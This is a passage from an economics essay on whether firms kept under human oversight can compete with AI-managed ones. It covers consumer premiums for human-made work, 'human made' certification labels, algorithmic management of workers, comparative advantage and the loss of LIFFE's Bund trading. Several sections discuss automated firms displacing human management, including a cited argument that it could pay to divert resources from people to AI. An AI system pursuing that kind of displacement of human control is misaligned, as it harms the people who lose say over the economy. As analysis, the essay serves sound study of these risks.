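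Much of the evidence for a human premium consists of people's opinions of human-made and AI-made work. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed, and even preferred, AI-generated songs until they learned how the songs were made. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, knowing the source made people favour human-made content but did not turn them against AI-made content. If that holds more widely, a human-overseen firm would gain more by advertising its own people than by criticising its rivals' use of AI.

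### Sales figures from real markets

Sales records show what people buy, not just what they say they would buy, but the human-made and AI-made products on sale usually differ in more than who made them. One much-quoted set of figures comes from CGTrader, a marketplace where designers sell 3D models to architects, film-makers and game studios. *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the company's own count for June 2025 to May 2026. AI-generated models made up about 17% of uploads but only 2.6% of sales and about 1% of revenue.

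Those shares imply that the average AI-made model sold for about two-fifths as much as the average human-made one. Buyers therefore passed over AI-made models that were probably cheaper, so they seem to strongly prefer human work.

CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, gives a simpler explanation, which is that customers want high quality and so far people make better models. The company's figures support her. About 20% of its customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one that worked well. This is the first of the three reasons to prefer human work, and it will hold only until the AI models improve.

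The comparison between uploads and sales may also understate how well AI models sell. CGTrader had accepted AI-generated models for only about a year, and it has more than two million models on sale, most of them presumably older and human-made. If one year's uploads were a tenth of the catalogue, AI models would make up less than 2% of it, so 2.6% of all sales would be more than their share.

Rogelberg contrasts these figures with a Stanford study that suggests the opposite. Goldberg and Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) examines one of the largest online marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists use as illustrations. In December 2022 the site began accepting AI-generated images as long as sellers labelled them. It still banned them in one large category, pictures of real brands, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

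After the change, total image sales rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, while sales of images made without AI fell substantially. The number of artists working without AI fell by about 23%. The site charges the same price for every image, so the AI sellers did not gain sales by charging less. Customers bought the AI images even though they could see the labels.

Goldberg and Lam attribute the growth in sales largely to better and more varied images. They counted an image as sold if it had sold at least once, which is a rough measure, but most images on the site never sell. Because the price was uniform, their data cannot show whether some buyers would have paid extra for a photographer's work. A journalist who needs a picture of a petrol pump is also unlikely to pay more for one made by a person.

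Small specialised markets did not protect human artists, and in some of them production shifted almost entirely to AI. Artists fared better in pictures of people, possibly because the site requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated face. Human illustrators also uploaded less on the art site Pixiv. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that those who drew the characters most popular with AI users cut their uploads the most.

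Differences in quality could explain both sets of sales figures. AI could already make a convincing photograph in 2023, but its 3D models still disappointed most of the customers who tried them in 2026. If quality does explain the figures, neither set is much evidence that customers care who made the product.

Smartphone apps are a third case. Dennis Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Rogelberg that coding agents had raised the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, compared with two years earlier, while fewer apps were receiving more than ten reviews. His data cannot establish why, but he suggests that inexperienced developers were using AI to make worse apps, and that customers may have avoided apps that were obviously made entirely by AI because they value scarcity and a human contribution. But if users' attention did not grow, each app would get fewer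 reviews on average even if the new apps were equally good and nobody avoided them. For example, 12,000 reviews shared equally would give 1,000 apps twelve each, but 2,600 apps fewer than five each.

### Gifts, single copies and coffee

The best evidence that people value a product because a human made it comes from products with personal meaning. *The Handmade Effect* (Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer, 2015) reports four studies in which people were more attracted to a product when they believed it was handmade, mainly because they felt it symbolically contained love. People preferred handmade gifts for those they loved but not for more distant acquaintances. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted it to express love than when they just wanted the best-performing product.

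Armin Granulo, Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2021) found a similar pattern with robots. People preferred human labour most strongly for products they use to express who they are. Stock photographs and one-minute computer games do little to serve that purpose, which may be why human-made ones earn no premium.

Rarity can add to the value of human work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. He reports that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, compared with only 21% for an AI-made print. Imas thinks people see AI work as something a machine could always produce again, however few copies exist.

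The 44% premium is for owning the only copy, so it overstates how much more buyers will pay for human-made work. If a print with many copies is worth $10 whoever made it, a unique human-made print is worth $14.40 and a unique AI-made one $12.10. Human making then adds 19% to the price of a unique print, enough to cover costs 19% higher than the AI maker's, but it adds nothing for a company that sells the same design to thousands of people.

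Automated firms can also make their products scarce. In earlier experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when told that a randomly chosen group could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they were not showing off. An automated firm could sell single copies too, though it would gain less. Sometimes buyers want a product because a machine made it. A portrait of Alan Turing by a robot called Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, according to Columbia Business School.

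Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker have tested more ordinary purchases by auctioning art prints in a laboratory. *No silver lining*, their 2025 working paper, reported that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production. With Timo Heinrich, they then extended the experiment to the general public and to mugs printed with short poems, and released the working paper *A Silver Lining?* (Hamburg University of Technology) in July 2026.

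*Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a planned experiment that removes differences in quality as far as possible. The researchers first select pictures and poems whose makers people cannot identify, then match the human and AI sets by how much people say they would pay. Each participant gets £12 and bids in ten auctions, knowing whether a person or an AI created the items. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them. The researchers predicted lower bids for AI work despite the earlier result. The planned sample is large enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence in the average bid, so the study could miss a smaller premium on a mug.

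Services may be different, because customers meet the person who provides them. Imas's leading example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its cafés and running them with fewer workers. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and good seats had led more customers to stay.

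Niccol has an interest in praising his own strategy, and Starbucks changed several things at once. Extra baristas shorten the queue as well as making the café friendlier, and customers would like comfortable chairs even if a machine made the coffee. To measure the value of the barista alone, Starbucks would have to compare equally fast and pleasant cafés with and without one. Still, a large business gave up some savings from automation because it expected to earn more with people, which is stronger evidence than a survey answer.

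Imas expects similar demand in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and guides, whose attention is part of what they sell. His argument is plausible, but an auction of art prints is a poor guide to how much a patient would pay for a human nurse. For now, the case for a premium is strongest for one-of-a-kind handmade gifts, such as pottery for a wedding, and weakest for downloads sold in identical copies to large numbers of people.

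### Chess after Deep Blue

People still play and watch human chess in enormous numbers, even though machines play better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat anyone alive. The largest chess website, Chess.com, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* helped bring people in. But matches between computers, which produce the strongest chess ever played, attract much smaller audiences than matches between people.

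This popularity has not made the world championship more lucrative. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for $2.5 million in 2024, about a third as much after inflation. Computers may have had nothing to do with the decline, since Kasparov and Karpov had one of the most famous rivalries in sport. Still, strong interest in a human activity does not always lead to higher pay for the people who are best at it.

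People who watch human chess are watching a contest between two players who get nervous, make mistakes and can lose. A better machine can't provide that, just as a car can't replace a marathon runner. Organisers also have to keep computers out, so tournaments scan players for electronic devices and websites close the accounts of people who use computer help. Correspondence chess, which gives players days to choose a move, allows computers, and nearly all the games in its recent world championship finals have been draws.

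Demand for human chess remains intact despite chess machines because the human players are the product. The same is true of football and largely true of live theatre. It is not true of bookkeeping, where the customer wants correct accounts and doesn't need to see anyone produce them.

### Do buyers get used to machines?

Customers' dislike of machine-made products may fade with familiarity, as lift passengers' distrust of push buttons eventually did. Cinema audiences adapted much faster. When films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed most of their silent-film musicians, perhaps 20,000 people, within a few years. The musicians' union ran newspaper advertisements that showed a robot playing music and urged the public to demand live performers, but audiences kept buying tickets for sound films.

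Public opinion about AI has so far moved in the opposite direction. Rogelberg cites Pew Research Center polls in which 52% of American adults said in 2026 that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, up from 38% in 2022. Knowing more about AI can also make people like it less. Scientific American describes experiments in which people who had learned how AI art is made did not find it more morally acceptable when they heard it had been exhibited, sold or praised.

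People's buying habits may change before their opinions do. The share of Americans worried about AI rose in the same years that AI tools became common at work. In Conlon and Schwardmann's first study, 83.4% of participants used such tools, and they showed no sign of paying extra for human-designed games. But Abel and Johnson found that the effect of their label did not differ for readers who were more familiar with AI, so familiarity may not be the reason. A proper test of whether buying changes first would repeat the same real-money experiment over several years.

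Familiarity with machine-made products should affect the three reasons for preferring human work differently. Someone who buys human work because they believe it is better will find out whether it is by using the alternative. But someone who wants a gift that another person made, or an object nobody else has, has no reason to change their mind after using a good machine-made product. If machines make almost everything else, human work becomes rarer and might even become more valuable to that buyer. Recorded music replaced cinema orchestras, but people who listen to recordings all day still pay a hundred dollars to see a band.

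## Does demand for human work keep humans in management?

Customers who pay more for human work usually deal with the person who does it, such as a barista, a nurse or a musician. They seldom meet whoever sets the prices, hires the staff or decides where to open the next branch. A firm managed entirely by AI can therefore earn the same premium by employing people in the jobs customers see. The Stockholm café, for example, has human baristas and an AI manager.

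Suppose a cup of coffee costs $2.20 to make in a fully automated café, $3.70 in one where an AI manages human baristas, and $4.00 in one that also has a human manager. If customers pay $2 more for coffee from a barista, both staffed cafés make more money per cup than the automated one. But the AI-managed café makes 30 cents more per cup than the human-managed one. To close that gap, customers would have to pay at least 30 cents more per cup for a café to have a human manager.

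Customers' preference for human baristas helps the human manager indirectly, because it makes the robot café a weaker rival. The relevant cost ratio falls from 1.82 (4.00/2.20) to 1.08 (4.00/3.70). In the selection model (with *k* = 0.5), the human-managed cafés' market share relative to their rivals' then halves in about 18 years instead of a little over two. Demand for human labour therefore slows the decline of human-managed firms, as the two-pilot rule does for airlines, but it gives no one a reason to keep human managers.

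### People who work for software

Ride-hailing and delivery apps already use human labour without much human supervision. Software offers drivers each job and sets the pay, and customers' star ratings help determine who keeps access to the app. These firms are still human-overseen because people run them, but software has largely replaced the supervisors.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied how Uber's software sets pay for its British drivers. Volunteers used their data protection rights to obtain their records from Uber, which gave the researchers data on 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. Until 2023 Uber advertised that it took a fixed 25% of each fare. It then introduced dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip.

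Uber's median cut rose to 29% and exceeded half the fare on some trips, although the mean stayed at 25%. Average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after adjusting for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records for a year before and a year after the pricing change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. The drivers who volunteered may have had more grievances than most, and the study cannot separate the effect of the new pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same jobs.

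Passengers could not easily have objected, because they don't see the driver's pay and Uber bars drivers from asking them what they paid. Uber's customers took about 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, nearly a fifth more than the year before. They may not care who manages the driver, or they may care but lack an equally cheap and convenient alternative.

Companies also use software to discipline workers. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a courier in Florence, died in a crash while working for the delivery company Glovo. Soon afterwards, Glovo sent him an automated message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms. The company apologised, and Italy's data protection authority later fined its local subsidiary €5 million. An Amsterdam court also intervened in Uber's dismissals. In both cases the pressure came more from courts, regulators and workers than from customers.

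Workers could protect human managers by refusing to work for an AI, or by demanding higher pay to do so. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they may do neither. The researchers hired 382 people to make iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft, in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly.

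Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average. An AI that followed rules devised by people paid 18 cents, yet its workers felt no less fairly treated and showed no detectable loss of motivation. Workers who got a lower rating than they expected resented it less when it came from this AI than from a person. But workers under a second AI manager, which paid only 11 cents, became less motivated and felt less fairly treated.

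If people at work react the same way, an AI-managed firm can save on wages as well as on managers. In the café example, if baristas' wages make up $1.50 of the cost of each cup, a 10% pay cut would raise the AI-managed café's advantage from 30 cents to 45. But the experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers could not talk to one another or form a union. Baristas with better offers elsewhere would also be harder to underpay.

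### Do customers want a human in charge?

Some customers do object to how companies use software behind the scenes. In five experiments reported in *When the Automated fire Backfires* (Yan, Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), people judged a company less ethical when an algorithm made decisions about its employees than when a person did. The objection was weaker when the algorithm only assisted a human, so a human-overseen firm could use the same software and avoid some of the blame. However, these ethical judgments may not affect what people buy.

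For their preferences to keep humans in management, shoppers also need to know who makes the decisions. In *Robots with hearts*, Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi found that people thought worse of a shop when AI handled tasks that call for empathy and human staff did the mechanical chores. They did not test analytical work, which makes up most of management, because customers in a shop hardly ever see it.

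In medicine, the evidence is mainly about doctors. Bhoumik and colleagues review one study in which patients resisted AI medical care even when it performed better than a human doctor, and another in which patients preferred human doctors for follow-up consultations because they expected more empathy. An AI-run hospital could satisfy both groups of patients by employing human doctors.

Across eleven studies, *Thumbs Up or Down* found that people were less pleased when an algorithm, rather than a person, accepted their application. Who made the decision mattered less when the application was rejected. A bank might therefore gain something by having a person approve loans, but an AI-run bank could give that job to an employee too.

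Customers preferred an AI to a human executive in one management role, checking that a company follows ethical rules. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, described companies that had given this job to one or the other. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to buy the company's athletic shoes averaged 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. For a bank, a combined score for approval and willingness to become a customer was 5.24 with the AI and 4.21 with the executive. The main reason was that people suspected the executive of ulterior motives.

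The scenarios encouraged that suspicion by mentioning that the company tied executive pay to profits. Real companies often do this too, so the suspicion would also arise outside the experiment. The result applies to enforcing rules that someone else has written. Nyilasy and colleagues accept that people generally do not want AI to make moral decisions, and the imaginary companies still had human executives.

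Business clients provide the clearest sign of demand for particular human managers. Investors in private equity funds often insist on a "key person" clause. If the managers named in the clause leave, the fund must stop making new investments until the investors agree on what to do next. These investors are paying for the managers' judgement, so their demand could disappear if an AI's judgement proved better. Many investors have already given up on human stock-picking. By the end of 2023, American funds that track an index held slightly more money than funds whose managers choose the investments.

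Clients may also want someone to hold accountable, but they can often get compensation without a human decision-maker. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Software can't lose a professional licence or go to prison, so a client who cares more about deterring betrayal than about getting money back has reason to want a person responsible. For legal advice, though, that person is the licensed lawyer, who need not run the firm.

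None of this evidence measures how much customers value human management itself. A café chain could test this by keeping the same coffee and baristas at every branch and telling customers at half of them that an AI was the manager. If sales did not differ, the preference for human work would do little to keep humans in management.

### When false labels drive out true ones

Customers who do care need a way to tell which firms or products are human. A label can help only if enough of the products that carry it are genuine. Suppose that buyers would pay *v* extra for a human-made product, that making it by hand costs *d* extra, and that a share *h* of the labelled products really are human-made. Buyers who cannot tell which ones will pay about *h* × *v* for the label, so an honest maker covers the extra cost only if

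*h* × *v* > *d*

If a handmade mug is worth $5 more to buyers and costs $3 more to make, at least 60% of "handmade" labels have to be true for honest potters to cover the extra cost. At 50%, the label adds only $2.50 to the price, and honest potters lose 50 cents on every mug. Some of them quit, which lowers the share of true labels and makes the label worth even less. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using used cars as his example.

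Checks and penalties can prevent false labeling, but if few cheats are caught, the penalty has to be severe, as it does for insurers that skip proper reviews. If a false label earns an author $490 and the chance of being caught is 2%, the penalty must exceed $24,500 to make the fraud unprofitable on average.

### Labels for human-made work

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, runs the largest scheme with published figures. It introduced its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that the Guild opened the mark in March 2026 to every author whose books are published in the United States. By then, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles.

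To use the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark, an author who isn't a member proves her identity to an outside company, then pays $10 per title. She signs an agreement stating that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of the text. The book gets a number in a public database, and she can print the mark on its cover. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, she may use AI to check spelling or compile an index, but using it to develop characters or plot violates the spirit of the scheme.

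Nobody at the Guild checks the manuscript, because it knows of no reliable test for AI writing. It relies on the signed agreement, reports from readers and the threat of a lawsuit for fraud or trademark misuse. Authors can normally certify only ten titles a year, which should discourage people who publish AI-written books by the hundred. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly that scammers don't like to put in much effort. That seems less reassuring when the author is a novelist with a reputation to protect who lets an AI write one book.

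Other schemes check more thoroughly. The Straits Times' *Who wrote your book?* describes one run by the French self-publishing company Librinova, in which software scans the book, then an auditor reads it and interviews the author. The British start-up Books By People examines early drafts and research notes, according to Últimas Noticias' *Books by People*. For films, La Nación's *El sello de calidad que crece ante el avance de la IA* describes the Human Made Mark, which costs advertisers 0.25% of a commercial's production budget, or $2,500 on a budget of $1 million. The trade publication Press Gazette now puts a "human made" badge on its own articles.

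| Label | Covers | Checks | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Authored | Text of a book | Identity and a signed agreement | About 6,500 titles by October 2026 |
| Librinova | Book | Software, interview and a human reading | About 200 works |
| Books By People | Book | Declaration, software and early drafts | Five publishers |
| Human Made Mark | Film, television or advertisement | Shooting records, set photographs and a signed declaration | Launched in April 2026 |
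| MadeByHumans | News articles and photographs | Software and editors | Press Gazette, with other newsrooms testing it |

The stricter schemes are much smaller, partly because conducting an interview costs more than collecting a signature. A $200 audit would add 20 cents a copy to a book that sells 1,000 copies, but $2 a copy to one that sells 100.

Software makes it cheaper to check whether manuscripts are AI-written, but it also flags the work of innocent people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 manuscripts are AI-written, and a program flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It flags 45 AI-written manuscripts and 19 human ones, so about three in ten of the flagged authors did nothing wrong. The Straits Times reports that the novelist Thelyson Orelien lost his place in the running for France's top literary prize after an anonymous account cited detection websites as evidence against him. He denies using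 AI. An author like him has a better chance of clearing his name if he can show his drafts and answer questions in an interview.

Certifiers do not always have a strong reason to be strict. Press Gazette describes itself as independently verified, but it owns half of the venture that developed the checking tool. In music, Hypebot points out that an artist rejected by one distributor can move to another. The BBC counted at least eight competing schemes, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). Digital Watch's *Human made labels emerge as industries react to AI expansion* reports that some of them let people download a badge with little or no checking.

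None of the labels in the table certifies that people control the company. An AI-run publisher could put "Human Authored" on every novel it sold, as long as people had written them, and the Guild sells certifications to publishers in bulk. Últimas Noticias reports that staff at three of the five largest American publishers already use AI to write emails, cover copy and marketing material without telling the authors. Another scheme, VerifiedHuman, lists a standard for organisations alongside those for writers and musicians, but it describes itself as a standard for creative work.

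### What organic and fair-trade labels can teach

Organic food has the same problem, since shoppers cannot see how a farmer grew the wheat in their bread. American rules require an accredited certifier to inspect each organic farm and check its records at least once a year. Certifiers must also test for banned substances in samples from at least 5% of the farms they certify.

Large frauds still got through. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer with organic certification, sold more than $140 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, most of it falsely labelled as organic. In 2019 he received a prison sentence of just over ten years. In 2017 the *Washington Post* traced 36 million pounds of ordinary soybeans from Ukraine through Turkey to California. False papers relabelled them as organic along the way, which raised the cargo's value by about $4 million. In 2024, new American rules began requiring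 certification for more of the traders and importers who handle organic goods.

Organic labels have survived these scandals because, as in the mug example, a label can tolerate some fraud as long as most of its users are honest. Organic inspectors can also compare the grain a farm sells with what its fields could have produced, and test the crop itself, which gives them an advantage over anyone who checks a novel.

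A label can also fail to cover the people its buyers want to support. Fair trade's minimum price goes to growers' organisations, which does not ensure that growers pay their hired pickers well. In 2006 the *Financial Times* reported that workers on four of the five certified Peruvian coffee farms it visited earned less than the legal minimum wage. A shopper who buys human-made goods to keep people in charge of the economy could make a similar mistake, because a label certifying that people made the goods does not certify that people manage the firm.

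### Certifying human control

Certifiers already examine how whole companies work. More than 9,000 companies hold the B Corp label, which requires them to change their legal documents so that directors consider workers and the public as well as shareholders. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lets auditors certify how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can meet either standard without having people approve its important decisions.

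A label for human control would need a check like comparing a farm's sales with its acreage. An auditor could compare the number of decisions people supposedly examined with the hours they worked. Three directors who each work 2,000 hours a year cannot spend ten minutes on each of 100,000 decisions, which would take nearly 17,000 hours. The auditor could then plant errors among the remaining decisions to see whether the directors notice them.

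Such an audit might be cheaper per sale than certifying every product. At $100,000 a year, it would add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million, so customers would need to care only a little about human control to pay for it. It would add 10% to the costs of a bakery that spends $1 million, but its regular customers may know the owner and not need an audit.

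## Can human-overseen firms keep trading with automated ones?

Shoppers may pay extra for human control, but many firms never sell to shoppers. A steelworks sells to carmakers, and a chip designer sells to phone companies. *Intermediate inputs* are goods and services that firms use up in making something else. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, they make up a little over two-fifths of American gross output, the total value of what every industry produces. In China they make up more than half. Total sales between businesses are larger still, because firms also buy machine tools and office buildings, which statisticians count as investment.

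Business buyers care mostly about price, quality and delivery time, and seldom about who made an input unless their own customers ask. Suppose a $200 chair contains $4 worth of screws. People who would pay 20% more for a handmade chair probably won't pay extra for one whose screws came from a company with a human board, so the chair maker has no reason to pay extra for those screws.

Many inputs cost so little that their suppliers have some protection from cheaper rivals. If a human-overseen supplier charges $5 for screws that cost $4 elsewhere, each chair costs only $1 more to make, and a busy purchasing manager may never look for a cheaper source. But purchasing software would look, because it can compare a thousand suppliers for next to nothing.

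Human-overseen suppliers could have an advantage in reliability while AI managers still make expensive mistakes. A carmaker that loses $1 million a day when brakes arrive late might pay more to a supplier whose human managers catch bad orders. But because the carmaker is paying for punctual delivery, it would switch to an automated supplier once one had a better record.

### How slow approval could shut a firm out

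*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes automated companies that end up trading mainly with one another, partly because they close deals faster. Suppose manufacturers buy parts through software that collects offers from many suppliers, compares them and signs a contract within a minute. A supplier whose manager takes two hours to approve a price will lose the contract. The supplier can avoid most of these losses by approving a range of prices in advance and letting its own software bid within it. It then loses only the orders that fall outside that range, such as very large ones or unusual designs.

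Losing even a small share of its orders can make it hard for a firm to borrow. For example, a supplier might fill 1,000 orders a month and earn $30 on each after paying for materials and labour. After $24,000 in fixed costs, it has $6,000 left, three times the $2,000 it owes in interest. If it loses 10% of its orders, it has $3,000 left, only one and a half times the interest. A lender that requires twice the interest would then refuse new loans, and the firm's own suppliers might demand payment in advance. The loss could be worse than this, because the orders that need a manager's approval are often the most valuable.

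An automated buyer should still be willing to wait for a slower supplier if the discount exceeds the cost of the delay. If a two-hour delay costs the buyer $50 and the slower supplier is $80 cheaper, waiting saves $30. A common standard under which every offer expires after sixty seconds would be a bigger danger, because a slow supplier could not make up for that by charging less.

### What comparative advantage protects

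The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The same can be true of firms. Suppose an automated firm and a human-overseen firm can each spend an hour designing parts or inspecting them:

| Output per hour | Designs | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated firm | 60 | 30 |
| Human-overseen firm | 10 | 20 |

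The automated firm is better at both designing and inspecting, but it gives up two designs for every inspection it does, while the human-overseen firm gives up only half a design. Suppose they trade one design for one inspection. If the automated firm gets 30 inspections this way, it frees an hour, makes 60 designs and gives 30 of them to its partner, so it gains 30. The human-overseen firm spends an hour and a half on the inspections, in which it could have made 15 designs, and receives 30, so it gains 15.

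Together the two firms gain 45 designs, or 1.5 per inspection. If they lose more than that to delay, errors and paperwork, no exchange rate benefits both, and they stop trading.

The trade also depends on the automated firm being short of machine time. If it can rent another machine for an hour for less than the value of 30 designs, it will do the inspections itself. The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited. But Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith allows for an exception. If energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

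A firm can have the same problem with its inputs. Suppose the electricity, space and materials the human-overseen firm uses in an hour would run the automated firm for 45 minutes. The automated firm could do 22.5 inspections with them, compared with the human-overseen firm's 20, so it can always afford to pay more for them. Ricardo avoided this problem by assuming that workers and capital stay in their own country, but firms in one economy bid for the same electricity and space.

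American horses lost their work in this way. The number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors and lorries replaced them. A horse could still pull a plough, but on most farms its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed and care.

Comparative advantage also protects workers more than it protects the firms that employ them. In the example, it makes sense for people to do the inspections, but they could do them just as well for an automated employer.

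### How London lost the Bund

Competition between financial exchanges is a good test of what happens to a slower, more expensive human process when traders can easily switch. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In the 1990s, one of the most heavily traded was based on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond. Members of the London exchange LIFFE traded it by shouting and signalling to one another in a pit, a method called open outcry. The Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt, which later became part of Eurex, offered an almost identical contract and matched orders by computer. People decided what to buy and sell on both exchanges, so this competition tested whether people should carry out the trades, rather than whether they should control the firms.

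*Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) puts LIFFE's share at about 65% in January 1997 and Eurex's at 40% that December, but *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) describes the two as almost level at the end of that year. The spring 1998 figures come from *Liffe still losing ground to rival* (Verity, 1998), the June figure from *Battle of the bourses* (Callaway, 1998), and the July and October figures from Pirrong.

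| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures trading |
| --- | --- |
| January 1997 | about 65% |
| December 1997 | 50–60% |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| June 1998 | about 10% |
| July 1998 | under 5% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% |

Callaway reported that traders in the London pit bowed their heads for a moment of silence on 5 June 1998 to mark the end of the Bund contract.

Pirrong cites an estimate that the labour and equipment needed to carry out a trade cost about three times as much on a floor as on an electronic exchange. But a trader's biggest cost usually comes from poor *liquidity*. In a market with few other traders, a large order pushes the price against whoever places it. This cost was similar on the two exchanges by late 1997, so total trading costs differed by only about 3%.

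Such a small difference was enough because traders want to be where the other traders are. In October 1997, a trade of 100 contracts was still about $4 per contract cheaper in London. The German exchange then capped its fees in January 1998, and its share jumped by 17 percentage points that month. LIFFE did not cut its fees until 27 March. By then many of its traders had left, which made the pit more expensive for those who stayed. A trade of 200 contracts was now about $6 per contract cheaper in Frankfurt for heavy users. Pirrong quotes an unnamed former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as saying that an exchange has "already lost" once its rival has reached 45%.

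With a constant 3% cost gap, the selection model used earlier can match this collapse from 30% to 19% in one month only if *k* is about 245 a year, nearly 500 times the assumed 0.5. But the gap actually grew as traders left. Human-overseen firms could face something similar if they sold through a marketplace that became less useful with every buyer who left.

But the cheaper system took years to win. The DTB launched its Bund contract in November 1990 and had only about 30% of the trade from 1992 to 1996. It might not have got that far without the German banks that founded it, which agreed in 1991 to keep trading there even though London was more liquid. Pirrong thinks such collapses will be the exception, because an entrant needs backers who control a lot of business and an incumbent that is slow to cut its prices. Eurex had no such backers when it later tried to take American government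 bond futures from the Chicago Board of Trade. Chicago cut its fees first, and Eurex won only a trivial share in its first months.

Customers can also slow a collapse by using both systems. In a draft titled *Competition between Exchanges*, Cantillon and Yin (2010) found that firms that belonged to both exchanges delayed LIFFE's loss by a few years. In an earlier paper, which this draft replaced, they had credited much of the German exchange's success to rules that let foreign firms connect to its screens, but they now found that these rules had helped only slightly. An automated manufacturer that kept a human-overseen supplier as a backup could likewise help that supplier last longer.

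LIFFE survived, and its total volume fell only from 197.9 million contracts in 1997 to 186.5 million in 1998, according to the CFTC's *Top 10 World Futures and Option Exchanges*. It still dominated trading in short-term interest rates, and in May 1998 a spokesperson told Verity that no electronic system could replicate the pit for such complex products. Within three years, LIFFE had moved those products to screens too.

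### Why some people stayed on the trading floor

The pits in Chicago declined much more slowly than the one in London. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced electronic trading in 1992, but its parent company, CME Group, did not close most of its futures pits until 2015, when they handled about 1% of its futures trading. The pandemic shut the remaining pits in March 2020, and CME Group (2021) announced that most would never reopen. The exception was a pit for options on dollar interest rates, where traders often combine several options in one deal. CME Group also offers those options electronically.

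The decline was probably slow partly because the same company owned the pits and the screens. It could keep both open and let customers switch at their own pace, while LIFFE's customers had to move to a rival to trade on a screen with enough other traders.

The New York Stock Exchange still has people on its trading floor. Some work for *designated market makers*, firms that have to keep trading orderly in particular shares and buy or sell with their own money when necessary. Others are brokers who carry out clients' orders. Markets Media reported that about 500 people were on the floor when the pandemic closed it in March 2020, and that they were useful mostly for large or complex trades.

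The closure allowed researchers to measure what these people contributed. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared affected shares with a control group and found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened and prices became less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). Roesch said the floor helps because people there pass on information in a way that electronic trading cannot, and because clients can give a broker some freedom to decide how to carry out an order.

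The floor lost most of its business despite this contribution. American rules used to require other markets to respect prices quoted on the New York floor, even when people there took several seconds to respond to an order. New rules that took full effect in 2007 let traders bypass any price that was not available automatically and immediately. Securities and Exchange Commission figures show that the exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009, although it automated most of its trading in that period.

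The people who remain work mainly where speed matters least. Mackintosh (2020) writes in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* that market makers and floor brokers get most of their orders around the opening and closing auctions. An auction collects orders over a period and carries them out together at a single price, so a person has time to think. Mackintosh, who was chief economist of the rival exchange Nasdaq, was arguing that these people do less to calm the market during the day than the New York Stock Exchange's advertising suggests. Exchange rules also help floor brokers by letting them enter some closing orders after the deadline for everyone else.

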